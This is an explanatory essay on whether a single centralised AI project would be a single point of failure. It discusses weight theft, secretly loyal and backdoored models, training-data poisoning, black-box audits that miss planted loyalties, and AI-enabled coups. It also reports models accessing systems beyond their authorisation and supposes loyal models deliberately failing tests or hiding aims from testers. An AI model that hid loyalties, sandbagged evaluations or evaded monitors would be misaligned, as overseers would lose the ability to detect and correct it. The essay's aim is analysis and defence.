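# Single Points of Failure in a Centralised Transformative AI Project

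## What a single AI project is and when it becomes a single point of failure

In a centralised artificial intelligence (AI) project, only one organisation is allowed or able to train the most capable AI models. A single point of failure is a part of a system whose failure alone makes the whole system fail, because nothing else can do its job. A centralised project could become one if it has the only very powerful AI system. If somebody takes the project over, or it builds a system with goals nobody intended, there may be no one left who can notice the problem, resist it or replace the project. AI policy researchers disagree about whether this is a good reason to prefer several projects, which bring dangers of their own.

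### Transformative AI, training, weights and alignment

Transformative AI means AI of any kind that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Related terms include artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and superintelligence, a system far better than people at nearly all of it. The differences seldom matter for the argument, which depends only on whoever controls the system having an enormous advantage over whoever lacks one. By contrast, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that the US government now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, because that is President Donald Trump's preferred name for the technology.

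Training is the process that produces a model. Developers start with a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, and set those numbers more or less at random. They run text and other data through the network, measure how far its predictions fall from the right answer, and change every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After a vast number of these steps, the model attempts tasks, and similar adjustments reinforce whatever scored well. For the most capable models, all this takes data centres full of specialised chips, which few organisations can afford. The expense makes a single project imaginable, because a government that wanted one would have to merge or stop only a handful of developers, rather than the thousands it would face with most technologies.

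Model weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model or alter it with further training. Because the weights are a file, copying them costs almost nothing compared with training the model. A thief who gets the file therefore has most of what the project spent years building, but the project or a body that supervises it can also easily keep a backup. The weights are also nearly unreadable, so an engineer can look at every number in the file and still be unable to tell what the model will do in a situation nobody has tried.

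Alignment is the work of getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend. A misaligned model pursues other goals, which nobody planned. Alignment is difficult because developers don't write goals into the network directly. They reward behaviour and hope that the dispositions behind it are the ones they wanted. A model that has the intended goals and one that has only learned what scores well can give the same answers in every test the developers think of. Even a well-aligned model can be dangerous if its developers have bad intentions, since a model that helped a small group seize a country could be fully aligned with that group. A project can therefore go wrong because of the people who control it, and successful alignment doesn't protect against that.

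### Forms one project could take

A government could set up a single project, or merge the existing companies into one and ban any others, much as the United States concentrated its work on the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. Several governments could set up a joint project modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and agree not to train comparable models at home. Or one company could pull so far ahead that no rival can match its models, which would require no law or decision by anyone outside the company. Supporters of a single project mainly want to end the race that gives rival developers a reason to skimp on safety, and to have only one set of model weights to guard.

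Calling a project "single" requires saying whether it is the only one in the West or in the world. The most careful comparison of one project with several, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), covers only the West. Forethought, a research organisation, assumes that Chinese development would continue, and thinks a Western merger might prompt China to centralise too and to try harder to steal the Western weights. If Chinese development does continue, most proposals for "one project" would leave at least two in the world, under governments that distrust each other. The existence of a Chinese project would not mean that it could or would rescue anybody from a failure of the Western one.

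Rules that several developers must obey do not count as centralisation. A licensing law or compulsory audit puts all developers under one regulator, but they remain separate organisations with their own staff and model weights. However, a licensing law would create a single project, even without requiring one, if only one firm could afford to meet its conditions.

### Where things stand in late 2026

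No centralised transformative AI project exists. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all train competing models, and American policy has so far left them separate. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence". The order covers federal agencies' terminology and does not affect who may develop the technology.

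On the same day, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic had earlier reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models under test reached beyond their test environments. Under the terms described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company that trains frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and after release. The controls should cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. A committee of independent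 board members receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

Nothing in those terms centralises development. The signatories start from the position that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Each company runs three of the four layers internally and hires the auditor who makes up the other. The accord does not pool chips or weights, or reserve any kind of training for anyone. The companies' only joint commitment is to meet regularly and work out standards and best practices, which might make their methods more alike without merging them. The signatories also allow that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but such a law would regulate several developers rather than combine them.

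The accord is weak even as regulation. It has no penalties or timeline, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign, as Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalised industry self-regulation, and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" while the Trump adviser David Sacks treated it as settled. A more important gap for single points of failure is that, although the four layers may help a company catch its own mistakes, none of them gives a rival company or the government a role when that company's controls fail.

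On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it is a task force that will coordinate the federal effort, consult companies, consumers and religious groups, and report to Trump and his chief of staff. Stan notes that it has no statutory authority or budget. In *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), Scott Kupor, one of the Force's leaders, suggests that its 120 days of work may end with different federal agencies each regulating a share of AI. Curi also reports that some officials in and around the group, including Sacks, distrust new regulation because it could reduce competition between frontier companies. The Force thus brings the government's own AI work together without changing where AI is developed.

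Two other arrangements are closer to a common checkpoint. The Commerce Department already runs voluntary reviews of new models, and Curi's sources told her that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all put top models through them. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump has also said he is considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, though he named no members. Either body would examine what several companies had built, without building anything itself.

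Public ownership is being discussed more actively than merger. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (2026) describes government holdings that range from small mining firms to the chip maker Intel, and names Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, as a possible next one. In June 2026 Trump told reporters that a partnership with the AI companies "would be a beautiful thing". Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026) compares this remark with the position of Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants the public to own half of each large AI company. By July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was also floating a plan for leading AI firms to give US sovereign funds 5 per cent of their equity, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The idea may well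 outlast this administration, since progressives are already working out how they would use such stakes after 2028, as Mueller reports in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (2026).

Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a few very rich men cannot be left in charge of it. He adds that people outside the laboratories cannot see into them, and so cannot tell whether those inside are building something that might kill everyone or are exaggerating to please investors. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, opposes both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" nationalisation, meaning equity stakes and profit-sharing. It argues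 that competition is how a society finds out which ideas work, and that a government with a share in the companies would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches deserve support.

Both sides tend to conflate ownership with centralisation, but a state can own several competing laboratories. The United States has had two that design nuclear weapons, Los Alamos and Livermore, since 1952, and it set up the second partly to compete with the first. A single project could also be wholly private. If the government took a 5 per cent stake in each of five companies, there would still be five projects, and the government would gain some income and perhaps a little influence. A half share in each would also leave five projects, but one owner might then be able to replace the management of all of them or order them to merge. Forethought counts independent centres of power, and by that measure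 heavy public ownership could remove much of the benefit of having rivals even if the number of laboratories stayed the same.

### Series, parallel and the conditions for a fallback

Engineers who study reliability begin with how the parts of a system depend on one another. Parts are in series when the system needs every one of them, as a chain needs every link. They are in parallel when one working part is enough, as with an aircraft that can fly on any one of its engines. If the parts fail independently, and part i fails with probability pᵢ, then

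- a series system fails with probability 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and
- a parallel system fails with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

If three parts each fail one time in ten, a number chosen for illustration, a system that connects them in series fails about 27 per cent of the time. A system that connects the same parts in parallel fails 0.1 per cent of the time.

Real systems combine parts in series and in parallel. A hospital may have mains electricity and a diesel generator in parallel, with both supplying power through one switchboard, which is in series with everything. In engineering, a cut set is a set of parts whose joint failure brings the system down, and a single point of failure is a cut set with one member. The mains and the generator form a cut set of two, while the switchboard is a cut set on its own. Whether a part is a single point of failure depends on its position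 in the system and not on how often it breaks, so even a very reliable switchboard is one.

AI projects can be in series or in parallel, depending on the danger. If the danger is that some lab releases a system nobody can contain, safety depends on every lab avoiding this, so the labs are in series and each new one adds to the risk. If the danger is a takeover of the leading lab, and another lab still run by honest people could expose or stop it, the labs are in parallel and each new one helps. Much of the disagreement over how many projects there should be is about which danger is larger.

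A second project does not count as a parallel part merely because it exists. A fallback is an actor, system or plan that can prevent or repair the damage after the leading project has failed, and to do so it must meet four conditions:

1. It has not failed too.
2. It is close enough in capability to make a difference.
3. It can learn that the failure has happened.
4. It can act before the damage is beyond repair.

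The requirement to learn of the failure is the easiest to overlook. A project whose staff have hidden a loyalty to one person in its model, or whose model is concealing its goals, may look very successful from outside. Detecting the problem takes both technical skill and a reason to look. Forethought expects centralisation to leave fewer actors with the expertise and incentive to expose malpractice, because it removes competing projects, which have a commercial reason to look for flaws in each other's systems. A sole project would have to be watched by people whom it, or its government, had agreed to admit.

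How capable another project must be to count as "close enough" to the leading one depends on the task. Noticing that a stronger model behaves oddly may take less capability than defeating it, and protecting a power grid may take less than retaking a government. A project too weak to resist a leading project that has failed might therefore still be able to warn everyone else. The time available to respond depends on how fast the failed project can make its advantage permanent.

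The four conditions are in series, since a fallback that misses any one of them is useless, so rescue is much less likely than a simple count of projects suggests. If, again only for illustration, a leading project and its rival each fail one time in ten, independently, the formula for parallel parts gives a 1 per cent chance that both fail. But suppose a surviving rival is capable enough with probability 0.8, learns of the failure with probability 0.8 if it is capable, and acts in time with probability 0.8 if it meets both conditions. If the leading project fails, rescue then works with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.46, and the overall chance of a failure that nobody corrects is roughly 5.4 per cent. That is about half the 10 per cent risk of having no rival, but more than five times the 1 per cent given by the formula.

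### Four hard cases

A project with ten data centres could lose several to fire, flood or a power cut and keep going, because the sites are in parallel. For the failures that matter most here, however, the ten sites are one part, because they run copies of the same weights, trained by the same people under the same management. If the model is misaligned at one site, it is misaligned at all of them. For theft, the sites are in series, because poor security at one site is enough for the weights to get out. Forethought similarly argues that some of the openings for an attacker grow with a project's total number of people and buildings, so a large enough single project could be harder to guard than several small ones.

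A project whose rivals are two years behind is harder to classify. By the definition at the start, it is not centralised, or not clearly, since other organisations are free to train whatever they can. Whatever went wrong at the leader may well not have affected the rivals, and they have experts who could recognise the problem and strong reasons to announce it. It is less clear whether they would be capable enough to respond in time, which depends on how fast AI is progressing. When progress is slow, a rival two years behind is a serious competitor. If AI has begun to speed up its own development, the same gap could leave the rival helpless. A leading project can therefore become a single point of failure gradually, without a monopoly, an announcement or any change in the number of companies.

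AI development can have a single point of failure without being centralised. If three companies all depend on one chip maker, for example, the chip maker is a single point of failure for all of them. That label means little unless we specify the kind of failure. If the chip maker stops deliveries, new training stalls but existing models keep running, which would be an expensive nuisance and might give everyone more time. If someone hides a flaw in the chips that lets an outsider into the machines, all three companies could lose control of their models at once, and none would be able to help the others.

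The last case is one project with a stored copy of last year's model. The copy protects against accidental deletion, but it protects against subversion only if it was made before anyone tampered with the model. If the project does not know when the tampering began, it does not know which copy to trust. The stored model is also a year old, and so less capable than the model it would have to replace or investigate. Most importantly, it is not running, so it cannot monitor the current model or raise an alarm. If only people in the failed project have access to the copy and to chips that can run it, it will go unused. It becomes part of a real fallback if it is held by an independent custodian with the hardware, staff and legal authority to use it.

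These cases separate centralisation from single points of failure, which discussions of the subject often merge. Centralisation concerns who may or can train the most capable models, while a single point of failure exists when nothing else could do the job after a failure. A centralised project might avoid being a single point of failure if it has a strong outside custodian, and an open market might still contain one if one developer is far ahead of the rest.

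### The argument as premises

The worry can be set out as four premises and a conclusion.

1. The project may fail, because people subvert it or because it builds a misaligned system.
2. It may not notice the failure, or may notice and not correct it.
3. Nobody outside it can correct the failure either.
4. The result cannot be undone.

Therefore one failure, in one organisation, could settle the future for everyone.

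The last premise of this argument does not hold for most technologies. After a bridge collapses or a bank fails, engineers and regulators change the rules and others carry on. Societies have relied heavily on this chance to try again. Transformative AI is supposed to be different because a failure could give a person, group or AI system a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all opposition, and the holder could use it to prevent any second try. Forethought regards permanent control by a small group as the most extreme outcome that concentrated power makes possible. Someone who thinks that power is never that complete, and that even the worst regimes decay, can accept the other three premises and conclude only that the project might cause severe but temporary harm, lasting perhaps a decade.

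The events of 2026 support the early premises more than the later ones. Models at three leading companies accessed systems they should not have, so small failures are no longer hypothetical. Basu relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, warnings inside the company did not prevent the failure, so the second premise has to cover failures that somebody notices but nobody fixes. But the companies disclosed these incidents, competitors and reporters could discuss them, and Stan reports that the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic. People also know how to repair this kind of damage. These incidents don't show how a far more capable system would fail, or what would happen in a world without the competitors.

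A project may fail, and it may overlook a failure, but this does not show that it may overlook the failure it actually has. The argument needs all four premises to hold in the same event. If they were independent, the chance of that would be the product of their four probabilities and could be quite small. People who take the argument seriously think the premises are not independent. Anyone competent enough to subvert the leading lab would begin with its monitoring. A model capable enough to be dangerous might also be capable of hiding its aims. And the lead that leaves outsiders unable to correct the project would also make the outcome permanent. If this is right, the premises tend to be true together, and multiplying their separate probabilities understates the risk.

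Each premise can also be disputed. A defender of a single project can say that it would fail less often because it would have more time and be better guarded, or that its designers could build in checks independent enough to catch what its managers miss. An advocate of several projects would try to make the third premise false by keeping an outside actor that meets all four conditions for a fallback. Forethought calls the question very unclear, but its tentative best guess is that one Western project would be a net loss because of the power it would concentrate. The argument here doesn't establish that conclusion by itself, because it covers a danger of having one project but not the dangers of having several. A reader could accept every premise and still prefer a single project if adding rivals made a first failure so much more likely that the extra failures outnumbered the failures that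 a fallback would fix.

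## How people could subvert the leading lab

Someone who tampers with a model's weights, training data or training software can leave the project with a model that no longer does quite what its developers think it does. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) calls this a loss of integrity, a term from information security. Stealing the weights is a loss of confidentiality, because the thief gets a copy but the project's own copy works as before. Information security also covers availability, which means keeping a system running. Companies lose customers when their systems go down, so the market takes care of availability, and weight theft is getting more attention than it used to. The paper argues that companies and governments have given integrity too little attention.

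If someone sabotaged a model to make it slower or less capable, developers would probably notice, because they measure speed and capability all the time. Subversion is harder to detect, because the model keeps its abilities and uses some of them for the attacker.

Subversion is a graver danger to a centralised project than theft. After a theft, someone else has the technology, perhaps someone hostile, but the project's rightful owners can still use their own model to respond. After a successful subversion, the project keeps working but serves someone else. The model keeps passing tests, and ministries and companies keep installing it and give it more access after each success, so even the people running a well-equipped fallback would see no reason to act.

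Late discovery also makes repair harder. Banerjee and Aarne imagine that Chinese intelligence corrupts an American company's coding agent in 2028, so that it secretly adds security holes to American software. The company finds out nine months later, and by then nobody can tell which of the new code is safe. Government and industry have to rewrite years of work. Any widely used model would raise the same problem, because replacing the model doesn't fix what it has already built.

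Stealing a model can help someone alter the original later, because they can study the copy at leisure for weaknesses. But permission to read a file does not include permission to change it, and a lab can guard the two separately. So a break-in that exposes information is not evidence that the intruder could have altered a model.

### Foreign states, staff, leaders and governments

Foreign intelligence services have money, skilled people and stocks of software flaws that nobody else knows about. They can break into a lab's network, recruit its employees, tamper with equipment it buys, or leave material on the internet where the lab will collect it as training data. Their motives range from stealing the technology to making an enemy's drones fail in a war. The main restraint on them is the risk of getting caught and facing retaliation from the country they attacked. Banerjee and Aarne still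 rate states as the most likely to try to attack a model's integrity, because states have the resources and have attacked nuclear programmes and industrial control systems before. They think terrorists might also try, with less skill and chance of success, and that ordinary criminals could make more money from ransom or theft.

An intrusion at Anthropic, reported in October 2026, gives some idea of how well a leading developer's outer defences hold. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that AI agents run by Cathedral, a security startup, got into the company's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and internal messages. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found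 in under 12 hours* (2026) adds that, by Anthropic's account, the researchers did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations, and the company's monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it.

A capable state could presumably do at least as well as a startup, and personnel records and internal messages would help anyone trying to recruit or impersonate an employee. But the intrusion exposed confidential information in the part of the company that handles sales and hiring, and nothing about it suggests that Cathedral could have copied a model, let alone changed one. However, the assurance that the weights were out of reach comes from Anthropic itself.

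Employees already have much of what an outside attacker needs to obtain, such as working passwords, knowledge of the systems and some idea of what the monitors miss. They may act out of ideology or grievance, or because a foreign intelligence service has recruited them. Junior researchers and engineers who handle training data and weights every day attract less notice than executives. Prosecution is a real deterrent, though the law has gaps. The American statute on economic espionage clearly applies when a foreign government is involved, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that tests whether computer-fraud law covers an employee who uses legitimate access to corrupt a model.

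In the best-known recent insider case, OpenAI found a recording device on 30 September 2026, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, and the company dismissed him. According to the criminal complaint described in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), security footage placed him near the room about six times, although he was not authorised to use the room. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

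The former OpenAI engineer has pleaded not guilty to a single count of secretly recording private conversations, and his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Prosecutors have pointed to his contacts with a member of the Saudi royal family but have not charged him with espionage. When a judge granted him $1 million bail in November, he said "there is no spy story that we're talking about right now" (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*).

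Prosecutors allege that an employee of a leading lab got a microphone into a room where its executives met, and that the company found it within days. The court has not yet ruled, and nobody has established who, if anyone, would have received the recordings. The charge concerns conversations, not models. The case is also little evidence of how fast a lab would notice altered training data, which a search of the building would not reveal.

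The lab's own leaders are harder to guard against than its staff. A chief executive can often override security controls, give a business reason for unusual access and influence the internal review that is supposed to catch abuses. Banerjee and Aarne cite Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as examples of what can happen when power is concentrated without accountability. Even a well-meaning leader may feel entitled to take control of the technology if they believe that a government is about to misuse it, or that a rival would.

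Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) ranks leaders within AI projects as the greatest risk, whereas Banerjee and Aarne rank foreign states first. These rankings can be reconciled by considering how the risks change over time. States already have strong reasons to try to subvert the leading lab. An executive who wanted to corrupt a leading model in 2025 would have needed a great deal of technical work from other people, and one of them would probably have noticed or talked. As AI systems take over the research, an executive could give the work to them instead, so the danger from leaders grows even if their characters stay the same.

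The government that oversees a lab may be able to subvert it without break-ins or bribes, by demanding access on national security grounds, dictating terms as the largest customer, or appointing the person in charge. Its officials might do this to stay in office or to get around civil servants and soldiers who refuse their orders. In a state-run project, it can be unclear what counts as subversion, because the project is meant to answer to the government and the head of state speaks for the government. Forethought gives the example of military robots whose makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when they conflict. The robots would follow some illegal orders even though nobody had hidden anything. A reasonable test is whether the system obeys an office within its legal limits or obeys a person regardless of those limits.

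### Secret loyalties

A model has a secret loyalty if somebody has deliberately made it advance a particular actor's interests and the people who run, use or audit it have not been told. Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), call the beneficiary the principal, who might be a state, a company executive or another powerful actor. If a developer publishes a rule that its model will favour the developer's products, the loyalty is not secret, and people who dislike it can argue about it, regulate it or go elsewhere.

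An ordinary backdoor is much simpler than a full secret loyalty. It makes the model do one bad thing when a fixed trigger appears, such as a particular phrase, and the model otherwise behaves normally. A model with a full secret loyalty needs no trigger. Like an employee who is secretly working for a competitor, it looks for opportunities in whatever it is doing and chooses how to use them.

A range of cases lies between these. The same group's summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, classifies them by how wide a set of circumstances activates the loyalty and how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do about it. A backdoor with one trigger and one action is narrow in both respects. A model that waits for a password and then pursues its principal's interests by any means it can think of is narrow in its activation but broad in its actions.

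If a loyalty depends on a trigger, testers who do not know the trigger may question the model for months without setting it off. There are more chances to catch a loyalty that is always active, but a model sophisticated enough to have one may also recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Banerjee and Aarne regard this kind of loyalty as the most serious long-term threat. They thought existing models lacked the awareness and independence to scheme for somebody in this way, but might soon have both.

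The closest public example of a secret loyalty fits the definition poorly. In July 2025 it emerged that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that xAI described this as unintended behaviour that arose from the model's knowledge of where it came from. If that explanation is right, Grok had no secret loyalty, because nobody had planted one. The episode shows that a model in public use can defer to one individual without its users' knowledge or consent. It is not evidence that someone could plant such a tendency on purpose and keep it hidden.

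A loyalty becomes much more dangerous once models help to build other models. A model that writes training software, prepares examples and marks the answers for its successor has several chances to influence what the successor will value. If it uses them for its principal, the successor may have the same loyalty and do the same for the model after that. Forethought describes a chain that starts with AI researchers inside the company and ends, some generations later, with military systems whose buyers have no idea of the connection. The person who began it would not have to intervene again, and an inspection at the moment of purchase would come very late. (A misaligned model might pass on goals of its own in the same way, with no human behind it.)

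Each generation also gives auditors another chance to catch the loyalty. Suppose, for illustration, that each audit has a 30 per cent chance of catching it. If the audits were independent, the probability of a loyalty getting through five generations would be 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. If all five audits used the same methods and had the same blind spot, a loyalty that got past the first would get past the rest, so the probability would stay near 70 per cent. It could be higher still if the loyal model helped to design the audits.

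The chain could also break for technical reasons. The model's loyalty might differ from what the principal intended and so be discovered, or later training might remove it. A loyal model is also of little use to its principal if it neither helps build its successor nor holds an important position elsewhere.

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means adding harmful examples to a model's training data. An attacker doesn't need access to the weights, and sometimes doesn't need access to the lab, because developers collect much of their training text from the public internet. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used to train its R1 model, and users could then bypass the model's safety rules.

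Researchers at Anthropic found that a larger training set does not necessarily protect a model from poisoned data. In their experiment, which Banerjee and Aarne report, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number needed did not grow much with the size of the model. An attacker therefore might not need to control a particular share of the data, which would be close to impossible for the largest training sets.

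The finding suggests that spot checks would probably miss the poisoned documents. If a training set held a billion documents, a round number chosen for illustration, 250 poisoned ones would be one in four million. An inspector who read a million documents at random would have about a 78 per cent chance of seeing no poisoned ones. Inspectors would have to check every document or concentrate on suspicious sources, and they would still need to recognise the poisoned documents when they saw them.

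The leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters, so applying this result to them is an extrapolation, though the trend within the experiment supports it. The experiment also involved planting a backdoor rather than a loyalty, and Banerjee and Aarne think it is unclear whether material scattered on the internet could produce anything as precise as a lasting commitment to one person's interests. An outside attacker also cannot tell whether a lab will collect the documents or filter them out.

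Insiders avoid most of these difficulties. After training a model on a broad mass of text, developers train it further on smaller, mostly private datasets that shape its behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that labs vet this later data less strictly than text from the internet because labs think of poisoning as an outside threat. An employee who knows how the filters work and can add to the later data is better placed to poison a model than a foreign intelligence service with 250 web pages. Poisoning therefore makes outside attacks possible, but it increases the danger from insiders at least as much.

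### Access control, data checks and audits

Labs can defend a model before, during and after its training. Access control limits who can change the data, software and weights, and includes keeping logs that nobody can secretly edit. Data auditing involves filtering the training data and recording where it came from. Model auditing involves examining the trained model, either through its answers alone (black-box testing) or through its internal workings as well. In case these measures fail, labs can also monitor the model while it is in use and block harmful actions.

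These measures depend on one another. Davidson's research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (Forethought, 2026) sets three conditions for a strong defence: nobody can swap out a widely used model, auditors examine the model, and the company keeps a tamper-proof record of everything that went into its training. If someone can swap the model, the public may not be using the one the auditors passed, though digital signatures on the weights can help protect against this. Without a full record of the training data, auditors have to find faults from the finished model alone, and Davidson expects that this will eventually not be enough. In January 2026 he suspected that the leading companies audited their models but met neither of the other conditions.

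He also guessed that black-box testing could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of that time. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), published a few months later, found in experiments that such audits rarely detected planted loyalties, even when the auditors knew whose interests to look for. Checks of the training data did much better, which is a reason to keep the record Davidson asks for, though they can miss poisoned data that looks harmless.

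Access controls that bind engineers but exempt the chief executive leave out one of the people they most need to cover, so Forethought wants security that holds against senior executives. Monitoring can also fail, because an attacker with access to the training process may be able to corrupt the monitor as well as the model. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends that evaluation tools come from a different source than the system they evaluate, but if only one organisation can build very capable models, there may be no other source of comparable quality.

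### From a loyal model to a seizure of power

The argument about AI-enabled coups begins with a weakness of all past rulers, their dependence on other people. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, civil servants can leak or delay, and a general strike can stop an economy. Even attempted coups are rare in mature democracies, partly because soldiers are loyal to the institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

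If AI systems can do these jobs, a ruler no longer needs the people who used to do them, and power depends on whom the systems obey. Forethought identifies three ways in which a small group could benefit:

- The systems might be openly loyal to the head of an institution, because that person insisted on it or because nobody specified when they should refuse an order.
- They might be secretly loyal to somebody outside the chain of command.
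- A few people might have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

Openly obedient AI, secretly loyal AI and sole use of the best AI each make the others easier to achieve. Executives whose research AIs openly obey them can order those AIs to make the next models secretly loyal. Someone with sole use of the best AI can ask it how to get obedient systems adopted, and whether the systems now in service would support a coup. A secretly loyal model might do poor work for everyone except its principal, who would then secretly have sole use of the best AI.

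The most direct way to seize power would be to take control of an automated army. People could exploit a faulty command structure or a hidden loyalty in its machines, or hack enough of them. A group with a large technical lead could instead secretly build its own force, even if the state had automated nothing. Subtler approaches would use AI to strengthen ordinary methods such as propaganda, surveillance and the gradual removal of legal limits. After a successful coup, the new ruler could replace even loyal supporters with machines and so avoid the defections that have brought down many regimes.

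A sceptic can object that all of this assumes AI much better than today's, either deployed through the army and government or concentrated in a few hands. Generals are cautious about weapons that might turn on them, and they would test such systems for years. But war, or the fear of losing an arms race, has often cut testing short. Coups have also succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene, so a partly automated force might be enough. The rarity of coups in democracies is good evidence about human soldiers, but it is hard to say how much of it carries over to machines.

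Forethought's paper argues that countermeasures could make the risk very low if work on them starts early enough, but it acknowledges that a powerful leader might remove some of them while seizing power.

### Why one project would be a better target

Forethought considers the risk significantly higher if one project alone develops the most capable AI, though still serious if there are several. Part of the reason is the size of the prize. Suppose that three labs each supply a third of an army's AI systems, an invented arrangement. Someone who subverts one of them controls a third of the force and has to reckon with the other two thirds. If one lab supplies everything, the same effort wins the whole force, and with it the systems that government, industry and the police have bought from the same place. Sole use of the best AI also means more when there is nobody else with anything close. (Whether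 one target is easier to protect from thieves than several is a separate matter.)

Subversion would also be harder to expose. An outside auditor would have weaker AI than the project, and might miss a loyalty that a stronger system had hidden. The army could end up buying its AI from the only organisation with the expertise to check it. Leaders might understate what their models could do, or have a loyal model deliberately fail its tests, and there would be no rival with similar technology to point out that the results looked too low. As AI replaced the project's researchers, there would also be fewer human witnesses. A government-centralised project might keep its technological lead for years.

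Forethought illustrates this with a fictional American project in 2030. Its director replaces the researchers with AI that answers only to him. He does not set out to become a dictator, but he comes to fear that the Pentagon will misuse the technology and makes all later systems secretly loyal to himself. Outside bodies test these systems and find nothing, because the competitors who might have caught him are gone and no other organisation's AI is good enough to detect the loyalty. When the president moves towards war, the director uses the army's robots to surround the White House.

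The strength of this argument depends largely on whether outsiders must be weaker than the project. A law could give the courts, the legislature and independent auditors the same models as the leadership, with enough chips to use them. Forethought recommends sharing such access, and advises governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks. Shared access would remove much of the advantage of having sole access to the best AI. It would help less against a secret loyalty in the model, since the auditors might be relying on a copy of the model they were investigating.

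### The defenders' advantages

Banerjee argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (2026) that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, because an attack by a person gives defenders more to work with than a fault that arises from training by itself. He doesn't claim that the defence is easy, or that labs are doing what it requires.

According to Banerjee, a human who wants to plant a loyalty in a model will probably have to tell an AI researcher to do it. Defenders can therefore monitor what people ask for, which is simpler than understanding everything a very capable model does. They can also rehearse the attack to learn what traces it leaves, though he says only that this might produce a reliable test. The list of likely beneficiaries is short. He estimates that it has perhaps 25 high-priority people, mostly senior officials and executives, and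 up to about 2,000 if it includes all insiders with relevant access. Auditors can test for loyalty to each of them by name, whereas nobody can list all the goals a misaligned model might have. Once investigators trace a loyalty to whoever planted it, they can remove that person, while misalignment may return in the next training run.

If several companies build models, those models are unlikely to share a secret loyalty, because one principal would have to subvert every company. A government that suspected one model could give the same work to models from two other developers and investigate any disagreement. This check may not work for misalignment, because labs that face the same technical problem could all fail to solve it. It could also miss a secret loyalty if several labs trained their models on the same poisoned source, but a principal could not count on that.

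A single project would weaken nearly all of these advantages. Defenders could no longer compare its AI with other labs' models, or could compare it only with models too weak to judge it. Rehearsing an attack requires defenders with about as much skill and computing power as the attacker, and there might be none outside the project. Records of what people asked the AI to do, and any finding that traces the loyalty to the head of the project, are useful only if someone the suspect cannot fire reads them. The short list of suspects would be least affected, since it would be no harder to draw up.

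Better design could fix some of this. An independent body could hold the logs, run the audits and have the power to suspend a director. But Banerjee himself thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull well ahead of the others as AI speeds up AI development. Rival models would then no longer provide much of a check.

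## How the only project could build a misaligned system without noticing

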